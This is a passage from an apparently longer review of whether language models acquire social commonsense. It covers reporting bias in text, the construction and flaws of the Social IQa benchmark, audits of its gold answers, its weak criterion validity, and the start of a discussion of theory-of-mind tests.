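The strongest model in these experiments was GPT-3, from 2020, so they can't show whether 2026 models still benefit from social knowledge graphs. They give some reasons to expect little benefit, though. GPT-3 needed only five examples of each relation to match a GPT2-XL trained on about a million triples. West and colleagues generated their graph with GPT-3, so a much stronger model probably has little to learn from it. A model that can read the whole story can also take account of Ella's water bill without looking anything up, whereas simple matching would retrieve mostly irrelevant triples.

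The student's results suggest that a graph may still be useful for training a small, inexpensive model. People can also read and correct a graph much more easily than a network's internal numbers.

Researchers could fairly easily measure how much triples help a large model. They could give one current model the same stories with no triples, with relevant triples and with irrelevant ones, and score its inferences about X and about others separately. If irrelevant triples helped as much as relevant ones, the model would be learning from the triples only what kind of answer to give.

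## Can a model learn from text what people rarely write down?

ATOMIC's designers paid people to supply social knowledge because ordinary text leaves out much of what everyone knows, a problem called reporting bias. Yet GPT-3 learned from such text and produced mostly sensible inferences. Reporting bias is sometimes enormous, but researchers have measured it mainly on physical facts, such as the colour of bananas.

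### More murders than breaths

In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), Gordon and Van Durme looked up everyday words in Google's counts of phrases from about a trillion words of web text.

| Word or phrase | Occurrences |
|---|---|
| laughed | 3,904,519 |
| murdered | 2,843,529 |
| breathed | 725,034 |
| hugged | 610,040 |
| was late | 368,922 |
| was on time | 23,997 |

"Murdered" appears in the text about four times as often as "breathed", and more often than "breathed", "inhaled" and "exhaled" combined. A program that treated these counts as real-world frequencies would conclude that people murder more often than they breathe. It would also misjudge how often accidents happen, because plane crashes appear in the text more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes, although motorcycles crash about 650 times as often per mile travelled.

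The counts depend on the method. Knext, a program that extracts general claims such as "a person may breathe", found breathing more often than murder. That was partly because it discarded claims about murder that named no victim, so the result doesn't show that Knext was free of the bias. The count for "was late" probably includes sentences about the time, such as "it was late", so the 15 to 1 ratio of lateness to punctuality is likely too high.

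### Why speakers leave out the obvious

Gordon and Van Durme trace the bias to the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quantity, which holds that speakers should say as much as the hearer needs and no more.

1. A hearer shares much of the speaker's general knowledge and can use it to infer one fact from another.
2. Stating a fact that the hearer would infer anyway adds nothing. Nobody says "I paid for the book and then I owned it."
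3. If the expected fact is false, the hearer will infer something wrong unless the speaker says so. People therefore mention an "Egyptian-born Canadian" but seldom a Canadian-born one.
4. Exceptions therefore turn up in text more often than they occur, and the usual case less often.

This explains why people rarely mention breathing, but not why they write so much about murder. To explain that, Gordon and Van Durme add that speakers try to be interesting. People may report even expected facts if they are important, such as the homes that a forest fire destroyed, and may leave out unusual facts if they are trivial, such as a scratch on someone's left arm.

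In a fairly direct check of Grice's principle, a later study found that writers name an object's colour less often when readers already know it. For *The World of an Octopus*, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) had people rate how often 521 kinds of object appear in each of 11 colours, then searched Google's collection of books for a colour word directly before each object's name. They found one in 5.6% of cases for things with a single typical colour, such as carrots, and in 20.3% for things that can be any colour, such as shirts.

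### Event frequency and probability of mention

The number of times people mention a kind of event depends on two things:

mentions = number of events × probability that someone writes about each one

Suppose that on 1,000 occasions an old person gets on a full bus. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Events | Probability of mention | Mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone offers a seat | 950 | 2% | 19 |
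| Nobody does | 50 | 60% | 30 |

Passengers fail to offer a seat on 5% of occasions, but these failures make up 61% of the mentions. A program that only reads the text finds 19 mentions of offers and 30 of failures. It would find the same numbers if passengers had offered a seat 190 times and failed to do so 300 times, and people had written about one in ten occasions of each kind, so counting mentions can't distinguish the two cases. Ten times as much text would give 190 and 300 mentions, which is the same proportion, so adding text would only make the program's wrong estimate more precise.

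Writers' phrasing often gives evidence of what they consider normal. In Gordon and Van Durme's examples, "Both my legs hurt" implies that people normally have two legs, and "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses often do. Similarly, "nobody even got up" in a story set on a bus implies that somebody should have. A program that counts events misses such clues, but a language model trained to predict every word could learn from them.

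### What goes missing from social life

Writers leave out some reactions because they are too obvious to state. A writer who reports that a girl finally got the puppy she wanted won't usually add that she is happy. Her happiness may still show in what follows, for example when she insists on sleeping next to the puppy. A model that learns to predict later sentences can therefore learn something about feelings the writer never named.

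Reporting bias distorts estimates of how often people break a norm much more than it hides the norm itself. People rarely write about ordinary compliance, such as passengers paying their fares and keeping their voices down, while stories favour dramatic violations. Someone who knew the world only through crime novels would badly overestimate the number of murders. But those novels also describe grief, pursuit and punishment, so the same reader would still know that people condemn murder.

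That advantage disappears when people nearly always follow a norm and a breach is too minor to report. Rules about how close to stand in conversation are probably like this. The visitor to the Kri had similar trouble in person with their seating rules.

The claim that people rarely write down social knowledge is mostly inferred from physical examples. Hugging and lateness are the only clearly social items in Gordon and Van Durme's counts, and none of the studies discussed here counted unstated reactions or cases of people following a norm. The inference is reasonable, since Grice's principle should apply to any knowledge that speaker and hearer share, but the size of the effect is unknown. Researchers could measure part of it by checking how many of the reactions that Story Commonsense annotators inferred are also stated in the stories.

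### What early language models predicted

Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, tested whether BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 reproduce the text's distorted picture of how often things happen. They used US statistics to estimate how often about 20 things happen in a lifetime, from blinking to being murdered. They then had the models complete sentences such as "The person is ___", for which BERT's most probable completion was "killed".

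All three models scored murder higher than breathing. The ratio was 8.5 to 1 in the web text, 2.5 to 1 for BERT, 4.6 to 1 for GPT-2 and 9.7 to 1 for RoBERTa, so BERT and GPT-2 were less distorted than the text on this pair. But over the whole list, all three models were further from the real frequencies than the text was. Shwartz and Choi measured the distance with KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows the more they differ. It was 2.94 for the text counts, 3.08 for RoBERTa and 3.77 for the other two models. They concluded that the models amplify the bias.

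The overall score deserves little weight, because thinking, breathing and blinking make up about 89% of the real-world total and no writer would mention every instance. Some of the real-world figures are also doubtful. Shwartz and Choi put arrests at 0.03 per lifetime, but the FBI rate they cite covers a single year. The lifetime figure is about 2.5 arrests per person, more than the 1.66 marriages they assume. In the text, "person is arrested" is about ten times as common as "person is married". With the corrected figure, arrests are overrepresented relative to marriages about sevenfold, rather than more than 500-fold.

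The method has a deeper problem. Training rewards a language model for predicting what people write, so even a model that did this perfectly would assign 61% to the passengers' failure to offer a seat in the bus example. Shwartz and Choi acknowledge that the models' scores aren't frequencies, but point out that researchers often treat them as a measure of plausibility. The test is good evidence against that practice. But a model could complete "The person is ___" with "killed" and still answer correctly when asked whether most people die by murder.

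The models' predictions of what happens next are more worrying for social commonsense. When a man received a parking ticket, one setting of GPT-2 predicted that he "was arrested and charged", while the older GPT predicted that he had to pay. When a man turned on a tap, the predictions ranged from running water to blood sprayed everywhere. An arrest makes a better story than a fine, but a model that predicts arrests will be wrong about what usually follows a petty offence.

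Shwartz and Choi also tried to use phrasing as evidence of what writers expect. For each possible answer on COPA, the test of likely causes and effects, they added statements of the form "this happened, yet surprisingly that did not". Accuracy fell for four of the five models. The models tended to overlook the word "not", so they couldn't use this evidence.

### Colours and the effect of size

"Green banana" is more than four times as common as "yellow banana" in Google Books. Paik and colleagues found that, for objects with one typical colour, small language models' colour predictions correlated more strongly with text counts (0.63 on average) than with people's colour ratings (0.40). They concluded that reporting bias inherently limits what a model can learn from text alone.

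A year later, much larger models did far better on the same objects. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) had the models complete sentences stating the colour of most objects of a given kind. The table shows how often each source gave the typical colour for objects with only one.

| Source | Correct |
|---|---|
| Google text counts | 43.9% |
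| RoBERTa | 42.9% |
| GPT-3, smallest version, five examples | 19.7% |
| GPT-3, largest version, five examples | 82.3% |
| PaLM, 540 billion parameters, five examples | 80.8% |

Without the examples, the largest GPT-3 model scored 71.2% and PaLM scored 53.0%. The examples probably showed PaLM mainly what kind of answer to give, as with GPT-3 and ATOMIC's relations.

Liu and colleagues suggest two ways the models could have learned typical colours despite the phrase counts. They may have learned from longer passages that state an object's usual colour, or learned that "most bananas" does not refer to the unusual ones. The result shows that text-only training need not reproduce this bias, but Liu and colleagues call it premature to generalise even to other visual knowledge. Extending it to social knowledge would be harder still to justify, because a carrot has one typical colour, while a snub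 can leave one person furious and another indifferent.

### Impossible events and unlikely ones

In *Event knowledge in large language models*, Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022) tested knowledge closer to social life. They gave five models pairs of sentences and checked whether each model assigned a higher probability to the more plausible sentence. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Example pair | Models | People |
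|---|---|---|
| The teacher bought the laptop / The laptop bought the teacher | 93–98% | 100% |
| The actor won the award / The actor won the battle | 86–93% | 99% |
| The nanny tutored the boy / The boy tutored the nanny | 74–84% | 95% |

The models almost always rejected impossible events but had more trouble with merely unlikely ones. Larger models did better on pairs like the last one, though the largest, with 30 billion parameters, reached only 84%.

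Reporting bias is one possible explanation for the difference, which Kauf and colleagues suggest but did not test. People write about unlikely events more often than those events occur, but they seldom write about impossible ones, such as a laptop buying a teacher. The laptop sentence may also be easier to reject because it breaks the rule that the verb "bought" normally needs a person as the buyer. The models' probabilities also depended heavily on wording. Across pairs of sentences with nearly the same meaning, the models' scores had a correlation of at most 0.56, compared with 0.90 for people's ratings.

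Some of the errors concern social roles. Only two of the five models preferred "The principal scolded the child" to "The child scolded the principal", and only one preferred "The craftsman taught the trainee" to its reverse. People found both pairs easy. Writers may be more likely to mention a child scolding a principal because it is unusual, but whether that caused the error is a guess.

All these results on text are now history. The models were released between 2018 and 2023, and far stronger ones have replaced them.

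### A warning from photo captions

Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) studied models that learn from pictures paired with text. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, they point out that someone who posts a photo is more likely to write "at the game today!" than to say that 37 people are standing behind a field. They looked at four things that captions tend to omit: position, number, negation and what comes before or after the moment shown. They estimated that only 0.1% of captions in LAION, a collection of about two billion captioned images, describe the relative position of things in the picture.

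They then tested 32 versions of a model called OpenCLIP, which differed in size and amount of training. Scale did not help with position or with before and after, and it helped very slightly with negation. It improved counting, but so slowly that reaching human performance would take several orders of magnitude more computing.

The title claims more than these results support, because other models did well on the same tests. GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 91.5% on position and 95% on before and after, but 22.2% on negation, slightly below chance. OpenAI has not published its training data, so outsiders can't tell whether the model improved through scale or through data collected for the purpose.

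The finding applies only partly to text. If people omit something at a constant rate, more captions or more novels won't change the proportion, as in the bus example. But OpenCLIP learns by matching pictures with captions, and it can usually match "a cat left of a dog" without learning what "left of" means. A language model has to predict every word of much longer texts, in which an unstated feeling affects what people do later. If the old man feels slighted, he is more likely to mutter at Dana than to smile at her. Text also includes etiquette guides and children's books, which explain the obvious because their readers may not know it. Kamath and colleagues tested no social inferences, so their study is weak evidence that large language models lack everyday social knowledge. It is better evidence that scale can fail when nothing else in the data reflects the missing information.

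### How the remedies compare

Asking people directly, as ATOMIC's designers did, works well for filling gaps that researchers have noticed. Kamath and colleagues had people write captions for the same 100 photos under different instructions, then counted how many captions contained each kind of information.

| Instructions | Position | Number | Negation | Before or after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the picture | 8 | 23 | 2 | 2 |
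| Include all four kinds | 14 | 39 | 52 | 44 |

In a separate trial, people had to write at least 50 words but weren't asked for particular information. They mentioned position and number more often, but still wrote nothing about negation or time. People supply what researchers ask for and little else, so a questionnaire that leaves out a kind of social knowledge won't collect it by accident. Having a language model write the data doesn't solve this, because captions written by GPT-4 left out similar things. Knowledge graphs written by a model could have the same gaps.

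Images can show what people rarely write about. After training on part of the colour ratings, CLIP, a model that had learned from captioned images, reached a correlation of 0.64 with people's judgements of other objects' colours, compared with 0.55 for the best text-only model in Paik and colleagues' comparison. Videos of buses could show how often passengers give up their seats, but not why they do it or what the other passengers think. People also film some events, such as weddings, more often than bus rides, so video doesn't cover everyday life evenly.

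Training on human feedback is the least tested remedy here. People rate a model's answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Kauf and colleagues left out models trained this way because they wanted to know what can be learned from text alone. Raters would probably mark down the claim that a parking ticket leads to an arrest, but most of them don't know how often passengers give up their seats. Feedback could even create the opposite bias. If raters prefer answers in which people behave well, a model may overestimate how good people's conduct is, which would fit the idealism that Yong and colleagues reported in GPT-4o.

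### Which gaps remain

Large models today probably miss few obvious reactions, because these reactions affect what characters do next and some writers explain them outright. The colour results also show that a large enough model can learn a fact that most writers take for granted.

A more serious gap is how often people follow ordinary norms. A model may learn that passengers should give up their seats without learning whether they do so 60% or 95% of the time, because even a large number of stories doesn't establish the rate. Petty, unwritten rules are another likely gap, because people don't mention following or breaking them. Researchers could test the first gap by observing how often bus passengers give up their seats and comparing that rate with a current model's estimate. The second is harder to test, because researchers would first have to find rules that hardly anyone has written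 down.

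## What does Social IQa measure, and can its scores be trusted?

Social IQa is a multiple-choice test of the kind of social knowledge that ATOMIC records. It appeared in 2019, and developers still use it to compare language models. Some models now score almost as high as people. The scores are hard to interpret because many questions have more than one reasonable answer and a model's rank on the test poorly predicts its rank on several related tasks.

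### From spilled food to a question

In *SOCIAL IQA*, Sap, Rashkin and colleagues (2019) turned ATOMIC's events into questions with the help of Mechanical Turk workers. One example is about spilled food.

1. A worker turns the event "PersonX spills ___ all over the floor" into a sentence about a named person, "Alex spilled food all over the floor."
2. Another worker receives this sentence and a question based on one of ATOMIC's nine relations. The worker adds detail to make a *context*, "Alex spilled food all over the floor and it made a huge mess", and adjusts the question if necessary. Here it is "What will Alex want to do next?"
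3. The same worker writes two right answers, such as "mop up", and two wrong ones.
4. Workers then answer a different question about the same context, which gives the researchers two more wrong answers.
5. The researchers pick one of the right answers at random and add the two wrong answers that follow least from it.
6. Three new workers answer the finished question. For the development and test sets, five more do so. The majority's choice becomes the gold answer, and the researchers discard questions without a majority.

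In the published version of this item, the wrong answers are "taste the food" and "run around in the mess".

Social IQa has 37,588 questions, of which 33,410 are for training, 1,954 for development and 2,224 for testing. About 29% of the questions concern what someone will want to do next, 21% concern how someone will feel, and only 12% concern motives.

Another 15% ask for a description of a person, as in "How would you describe Alex?" This wording asks for the reader's own judgment, but a model could also find the gold answer by predicting what the workers would say, as with ATOMIC's descriptions of X.

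### Wrong answers that are right for another question

The fourth step is called question-switching. For the spilled food, the other question was "What did Alex need to do before this?", and its answers included "have slippery hands" and "get ready to eat". Both are sensible things to say about the accident and are wrong only because they describe what came before it.

The Story Cloze Test was flawed because people write differently when they are deliberately writing a wrong ending. The workers who wrote "have slippery hands" were trying to answer correctly, so their answers should not have the same flaw. A model also has to use the question, since all the answers fit the context.

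To check the style, Sap and colleagues used a dictionary that rates words for pleasantness, intensity and dominance (how much control they suggest). They compared the average ratings of right and wrong answers using Cohen's d:

d = (average of one group − average of the other) / standard deviation

In an invented example, if right answers had an average pleasantness of 0.6 and wrong ones 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.2, d would be 0.5. Researchers usually call a value below 0.2 small. d was at most 0.1 between the switched answers and the right ones. The wrong answers that workers wrote on purpose differed much more from the right ones in pleasantness and dominance, but not in intensity.

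This is good evidence that switching removes clues in the tone of the answers, but it does not cover their length or grammar. Switching can even add a grammatical clue. In another item, Kai used Will's computer to buy something from Amazon, and the question is what Kai will want to do next. One option, "wanted to save money on shipping", seems to answer a question about why Kai did it, and a model could reject it for its past tense alone.

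### What BERT could do with less than the whole question

On random samples of 900 questions, people chose the gold answer 86.9% of the time in the development set and 84.4% in the test set. The best model in 2019, BERT-large, scored 64.5% on the test set after fine-tuning. Sap and colleagues also trained versions of BERT-large that received only part of each development item.

| What BERT-large received | Accuracy on the development set |
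|---|---|
| Context, question and answers | 66.0% |
| Question and answers | 52.7% |
| Context and answers | 52.1% |
| Answers only | 45.5% |
| (Guessing) | 33.3% |

Given only the answers, BERT still scored 12 points above chance, so question-switching had not removed every clue. But the answers alone account for only about 37% of its gain over guessing, compared with about 80% on SWAG. By this measure, Social IQa was a clear improvement, although a stronger model might find clues that BERT missed.

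Some of those 12 points may reflect social knowledge. Anyone who saw only the answers "taste the food", "mop up" and "run around in the mess" would probably choose "mop up", because adults clean up messes more often than they run around in them. But a model could also choose it by always preferring the best-behaved option, and that rule would be bad at predicting what people like Dana do on the bus.

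BERT's mistakes were often about time or about who felt what. In one item, Alex beats the older and stronger Aubrey at arm wrestling, and the question is how Alex feels. BERT chose "ashamed", which fits Aubrey. The only option that suits a winner is "boastful", though Alex may simply be pleased. A model that mixes up who feels what would also have trouble learning norms, since it could confuse the feelings of someone who broke a rule with those of the person harmed.

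### Scores since 2019

Sap and colleagues extended BERT's learning curve and estimated that it would need nearly a million training questions to score above 80%. Better models raised scores without a larger Social IQa, and one passed 80%. *UNICORN on RAINBOW* (2021) reports public leaderboard scores of 76.7% for RoBERTa-large and 83.2% for Unicorn, a model trained on several commonsense benchmarks. The human score on the leaderboard was 88.1%.

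Much larger models then appeared to do far worse, mainly because of how researchers tested them. *In Case You Missed It* (Borchmann, 2024) compared two methods. The first measures the probability the model assigns to each answer after the question, without showing it the other answers. The second shows the model all three answers and has it pick one, as people do. Llama 3 70B scored 51.2% with the first method and 72.9% with the second. Its developers had reported 52.2%, so they had probably used the first. Borchmann notes that other researchers had cited the large gap between models and people on Social IQa as a sign that models lacked social intelligence. Most of that gap disappeared when the models could compare the answers.

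*Garbage In, Reasoning Out?* (Mousavi, Cecchinato and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on the whole development set, showing them all the answer choices. The newest scores in the table come from *Olmo 3* (2025), which compares small models with seven to nine billion parameters.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| BERT-large, fine-tuned (2019) | 64.5% |
| Unicorn, fine-tuned (2021) | 83.2% |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 81% |
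| o1-preview (2024) | 80% |
| Olmo 3 7B (2025) | 80.3% |
| Qwen3 8B (2025) | 83.3% |

The researchers used different methods and sometimes different parts of the dataset, so small differences between scores mean nothing. But scores have stayed between 80% and 83% since 2021, and a small model does as well as GPT-4. This is odd, especially since the development questions have been public for years and newer models may have seen them in training, which should have raised their scores. The most likely explanation is that the gold answers are unreliable. If a sensible person would reject many of them, a model can't get much above 83% by reasoning well.

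Newer tests suggest that questions of this form are now easy for strong models. *ZenGen* (2026) reports that 20 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, averaged 94.5% on the questions with a single right choice in a new test of social understanding. On the whole test, which also included harder kinds of question, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored only 72.1%. Some of the problems are about norms, and a model can fail them by applying a general moral rule without considering a person's role or the institution involved.

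### When the gold answer is not the most plausible

Some Social IQa questions, like many in HellaSwag, have several good answers. For *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning* (2024), Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues took 125 items from Social IQa and 125 from CommonsenseQA, which tests more general knowledge. Five people rated each answer from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). Nobody rated more than one answer to the same question, so the raters were not comparing the options.

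In one item, Ash "redeemed themselves after retaking the test they failed", and the question is how Ash will feel.

| Answer | Ratings | Average |
|---|---|---|
| relieved | 5, 2, 5, 5, 4 | 4.2 |
| accomplished | 4, 2, 5, 2, 5 | 3.6 |
| proud | 4, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 4.8 |

Raters gave "proud" the highest average rating, but it is not the gold answer. Their top-rated answer differed from the gold one in 22.4% of the items from each benchmark.

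That does not mean that 22.4% of the gold answers are wrong, because an average of five ratings is unstable. If the person who gave "relieved" a 2 had given it a 5, it would have tied with "proud". Palta and colleagues also had people choose the best answer with all the options in view, and the majority agreed with the gold answer in more than 87% of items. The gold answer to Ash's question may be acceptable, but answering requires choosing between feelings that Ash could easily have at the same time.

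The ratings did help identify real problems, though. The researchers read the 28 suspect items from Social IQa, and most were ambiguous or had answers that didn't fit the question. Most of the 28 other items they read for comparison had no obvious fault. People chose the gold answer on 71.2% of the suspect items and 94.4% of the rest. GPT-4 chose it on 53.8% and 89.9%, so much of its apparent weakness came from a small number of doubtful questions.

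### An audit of the development set

Mousavi and colleagues checked all 1,954 development questions. Two researchers reviewed each one under the supervision of a third. They judged 576 (29.5%) to be faulty.

| Type of fault | Questions | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | 85 | duplicates, incomplete questions, broken grammar |
| Semantic | 361 | actions given to the wrong person, events in the wrong order, several equally good answers |
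| Pragmatic | 130 | answers that no reasonable person would give, unrealistic reactions |

All five models did better on the 1,378 questions that remained.

| Model | All questions | Cleaned set |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 56% | 63% |
| GPT-3.5 | 71% | 80% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71% | 79% |
| GPT-4 | 81% | 90% |
| o1-preview | 80% | 92% |

These figures also show roughly how the models did on the 576 faulty questions that the researchers removed. GPT-4 got about 1,583 of all the questions right and about 1,240 of the clean ones, so it must have chosen the gold answer to about 343 of the faulty ones, or 60%. The figure for o1-preview is about 51%. Guessing would give 33%, so many of the faulty questions still had an answer that a model could identify as the expected one.

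The comparison by Mousavi and colleagues gives no reason to think that o1-preview was better than people at these questions. They write that its 92% surpasses human accuracy, but that score is for the cleaned set, while the human figure they cite, 87%, is for the original questions. People would probably do better on the cleaned set too, since people in the sample of Palta and colleagues scored 94.4% on the items without suspect answers.

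Mousavi and colleagues used the models' answers to help find faulty questions. If the reviewers looked harder at questions the models had missed, removing the faulty ones would raise the models' scores even if the faults hadn't affected the models' answers. Reviewers who hadn't seen any model's answers could settle whether the faults matter.

The same audit found faults in two other tests of social understanding. ToMi consists of computer-generated stories in which people move objects around, followed by questions such as where a character thinks an object is. In a batch of 600 questions, 50 had the wrong gold answer. In 126 questions, the program had put the story in the wrong category, for instance by labelling a character's false belief as true. In 270, it had mixed up the characters' roles. The scoring was also too strict, because a model that correctly named the room could lose the point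 for not naming the box. After the researchers corrected these faults, GPT-4's score rose from 70% to 85%.

FauxPas-EAI has 44 short stories, half of which contain a tactless remark or a similar blunder. Removing the four faulty stories raised GPT-4's score by only two points, to 84%. But the usual scoring method compared the text of a model's answer with that of the reference answer, so it could reject a correct answer that was worded differently. Researchers also normally ask models the four questions about each story separately, whereas people see them together. On the stories from a clinical test, GPT-4 got all four questions right in 39% of cases when they were asked separately, and in 67% when each prompt included the earlier questions and its answers.

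### What cleaning can't fix

Cleaning removes questions where the score depended partly on luck, so the score on the remaining questions better measures how often a model finds a good answer. It doesn't show how the model finds that answer. When Mousavi and colleagues had GPT-4o reword each clean question in five ways, all the models' scores changed noticeably. They concluded that the models rely on particular wordings rather than reasoning.

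That conclusion is too strong. The researchers checked only 15% of the rewordings by hand, so GPT-4o may have changed the meaning of others. They also did not test people on the rewordings. Models had little trouble with reworded HellaSwag items. A model that can infer that Alex will clean up may also make more mistakes when the wording is clumsy. Still, the changes show that a difference of a few points between two models on a single wording is not reliable.

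Cleaning can also exclude the cases on which people disagree, as Frazier and colleagues' selection of plot entries did. The 361 semantic faults include questions with several equally good answers. Leaving out stories like Ash's makes the scoring fairer, but it also leaves fewer cases where a model must recognise that more than one reaction is likely.

### Do the scores predict anything else?

A test can be free of faults and still be of little use if its scores don't predict performance on other tasks that need the same ability. The degree to which they do is called *criterion validity*. A driving theory test, for example, has high criterion validity if its scores predict how well people drive. Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, examined whether commonsense benchmarks have criterion validity.

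They tested 23 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on Social IQa, HellaSwag and two other commonsense benchmarks. They also used a revised version of each, including GoldenSwag and the cleaned Social IQa. They then tested the same models on eight other tasks. Three social tasks involved inferring what a speaker feels, recognising types of sarcasm, and working out what someone with a false belief will do. Another three were about what speakers suggest, take for granted or indirectly request. The last two were about when things happen in a conversation and whether a series of physical events is possible.

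For each pair of tests, the researchers compared the models' rankings using Spearman's correlation. When there are no ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Identical rankings give 1, opposite ones give −1, and unrelated ones give about 0. If four models keep the same order except that the first two change places, Σd² is 2 and ρ is 0.8.

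Social IQa's average correlation with the eight tasks was only 0.28. A model's rank on Social IQa differed from its rank on another task by 6.3 places on average, compared with about 7.7 if the rankings were unrelated. The cleaned version had the same average correlation. Most of the other revised benchmarks also ranked models much as the originals did, and none was consistently better at predicting performance on the further tasks.

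Results differed greatly between tasks, which the averages don't show. The commonsense benchmarks best predicted accuracy on the false-belief task and the task about physical events. They also predicted accuracy on sarcasm to some extent, though not by every measure. For the tasks on the speaker's feelings, indirect requests, things taken for granted and the timing of events, Gevers and Daelemans found no positive correlation that remained significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

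Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, so even the stronger correlations might not reflect social knowledge. As controls, the researchers used a test of grammar, a test of mathematics and logic, and a set of difficult science questions. Scores on the mathematics and logic test also predicted the false-belief results. After the researchers adjusted for control scores, model size and model family, none of the correlations with commonsense scores remained statistically significant.

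Another analysis used five of the six families to predict the results of the sixth. Adding the combined score on the commonsense benchmarks to model size and the controls clearly improved predictions for false beliefs and physical events, with a smaller improvement for things taken for granted. So the benchmarks contain some information that the controls lack, but the combined score doesn't show how much Social IQa contributed.

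Social IQa had no clear advantage over the other benchmarks in predicting the social tasks, though it should have had one if it measured a distinct social ability. Physical IQa, which is about objects and tools, had a higher average correlation with the eight tasks (0.38) than Social IQa did, and WinoGrande, which tests what pronouns refer to, had a correlation of 0.88 with the false-belief task. This is the strongest evidence against the usual reading of a Social IQa score, because it suggests that the score mainly reflects something that several benchmarks share.

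### How much weight can this study bear?

The study's negative results are weaker than they look, because some of the tasks were very small. The task about speakers' feelings had only 31 items. If a model would get half of such items right in the long run, the standard error of its score is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 31) ≈ 0.09

or nine percentage points. Two equally good models could easily score 45% and 60%, which would put them in the wrong order and lower every correlation with that task. The timing task had 60 items and the one on indirect requests about 64. The false-belief task, with about 192, was among the largest, which may be one reason why the benchmarks predicted it better. Size can't be the whole explanation, since the benchmarks also predicted the physical task, which had only about 100 items.

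The 23 models date from 2022 to 2024 and range from one billion to 72 billion parameters, so none is comparable to the best models of 2026. Models from the same family resemble one another, so these 23 provide less evidence than 23 unrelated ones would. The nine oldest were trained only to predict text, while the other 14 were also trained to follow instructions, which could affect the rankings on some tasks more than on others.

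Gevers and Daelemans also scored every task by the probability that a model gave to each answer, because this method worked for all the tasks. But it resembles the method that made Llama 3 70B score 22 points lower on Social IQa, so a model's rank may depend partly on how well the method suits it. Repeating the study with current models, several hundred items for each task and all the possible answers shown to the model would be much more informative. Until then, a high score on Social IQa is evidence that a model can answer such questions, but only weak evidence that it understands people in other situations.

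### Scoring against many people's answers

Some of these problems would disappear if a question didn't need a single gold answer. Cheng, Boratko and colleagues (2024), in *Every Answer Matters*, collected 100 answers from different people to each of 101 questions about everyday sentences. If someone boils water, for example, the purpose may be to make tea, to cook or to kill germs. The researchers group answers that mean the same thing and calculate each group's share. They then have a model answer the question many times, match its answers to the groups, and compare the two sets of shares using KL divergence, as Shwartz and Choi did for the frequencies of events:

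D = Σ P(a) log (P(a) / M(a))

P(a) is the share of people who gave answer a, and M(a) is the model's share for the same answer. In this invented example, answers from people and two models describe how Ash feels after passing the test.

| | Proud | Relieved | Accomplished | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 45% | 35% | 20% | 0 |
| Model A | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0.01 |
| Model B | 90% | 5% | 5% | 0.65 |

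On a multiple-choice test, both models would choose "proud" and get the same mark. The new score shows that Model B greatly underestimates how many people would say "relieved". This matters because a model that predicts only the most common reaction will be wrong about many people.

The method is expensive. Cheng and colleagues paid 15 cents an answer, or $15 a question, so covering Social IQa's development set would cost about $29,000. Someone also has to group the answers that mean the same thing, and the score would change depending on whether "proud" and "accomplished" were grouped together. The existing questions are mostly about who does something, why, when, where and with what, and none are about how another person will feel.

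Split answers to questions about feelings are hard to interpret, because a person can feel two things at once. If 45 people say "proud" and 35 say "relieved", they may disagree about Ash, or they may all think that Ash feels both and have mentioned only one. Rating each answer separately, as Palta and colleagues did, avoids this problem, because a rater can call both feelings very likely. Researchers could keep Social IQa's questions, have both people and a model rate every answer this way, and measure how close the model's ratings are to people's. They would need more than five raters for each answer, but far fewer than 100 people for each question.

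## Do language models understand characters' minds?

Many Social IQa questions are about how a typical person would feel or act. A model can answer the question about Alex by using the general fact that people usually clean up spilled food, without tracking Alex's own beliefs. General facts like this aren't enough for the version of the bus story in which a long coat hides Dana's plaster cast and the other passengers go on disapproving. A model that relied on typical reactions would predict that they sympathise with an injured passenger. To predict their disapproval, it has to separate what the passengers could see from the other information in the story.

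A model that failed to do so could also learn the wrong norm. If it assumed the passengers knew about the broken leg, it would take their stares as evidence that injured people should give up their seats.

Psychologists use the term *theory of mind* for the ability to attribute beliefs, wants and feelings to others and to use them to explain and predict behaviour. Researchers disagree about whether language models have this ability, partly because they disagree about what would count as having it.

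### The false-belief task and its control

In a *false-belief task*, a character believes something the reader knows is false. Psychologists developed such tasks in the 1980s to study children. In the best-known one, Sally leaves a ball in a basket and goes away, and Ann moves it to a box. Sally should look for the ball in the basket, because she didn't see Ann move it.

ToMi, the computer-generated test in which Mousavi and colleagues found many faults, uses similar stories. In one, Noah and Nathan are in a garden, and a banana is in a basket there. Nathan leaves, then Noah moves the banana to a suitcase. Nathan should still look for it in the basket. We can make a true-belief control by swapping the last two events. Nathan then sees the banana go into the suitcase before he leaves, so he should look for it there.

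The control matters because a model can get one version right by following a crude rule.

| Rule | False-belief version | True-belief version |
|---|---|---|
| Name the place where the banana is now | wrong | right |
| Name the place where the banana was first | right | wrong |
| Name the last place where Nathan saw the banana | right | right |

If a test has equal numbers of both versions, the first two rules each score 50%, the same as guessing. If it has only false-belief stories, the second rule scores 100%. The third rule gives the right answer in both versions, but a simple program could follow it by recording who was present at each move. Whether that program would have theory of mind depends on the definition of the term.

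### Two definitions

Under a behavioural definition, a model has theory of mind if it predicts people's actions as accurately as someone who tracks their beliefs and desires, across a wide enough range of situations. It doesn't matter how the model does this. A simple program that can handle only stories about moved objects would not qualify, because its range is too narrow.

Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, argue for a stricter definition. They point out that psychologists call the ability a theory because it consists of a single set of principles about how mental states cause behaviour. On this causal-model definition, a model's predictions must be

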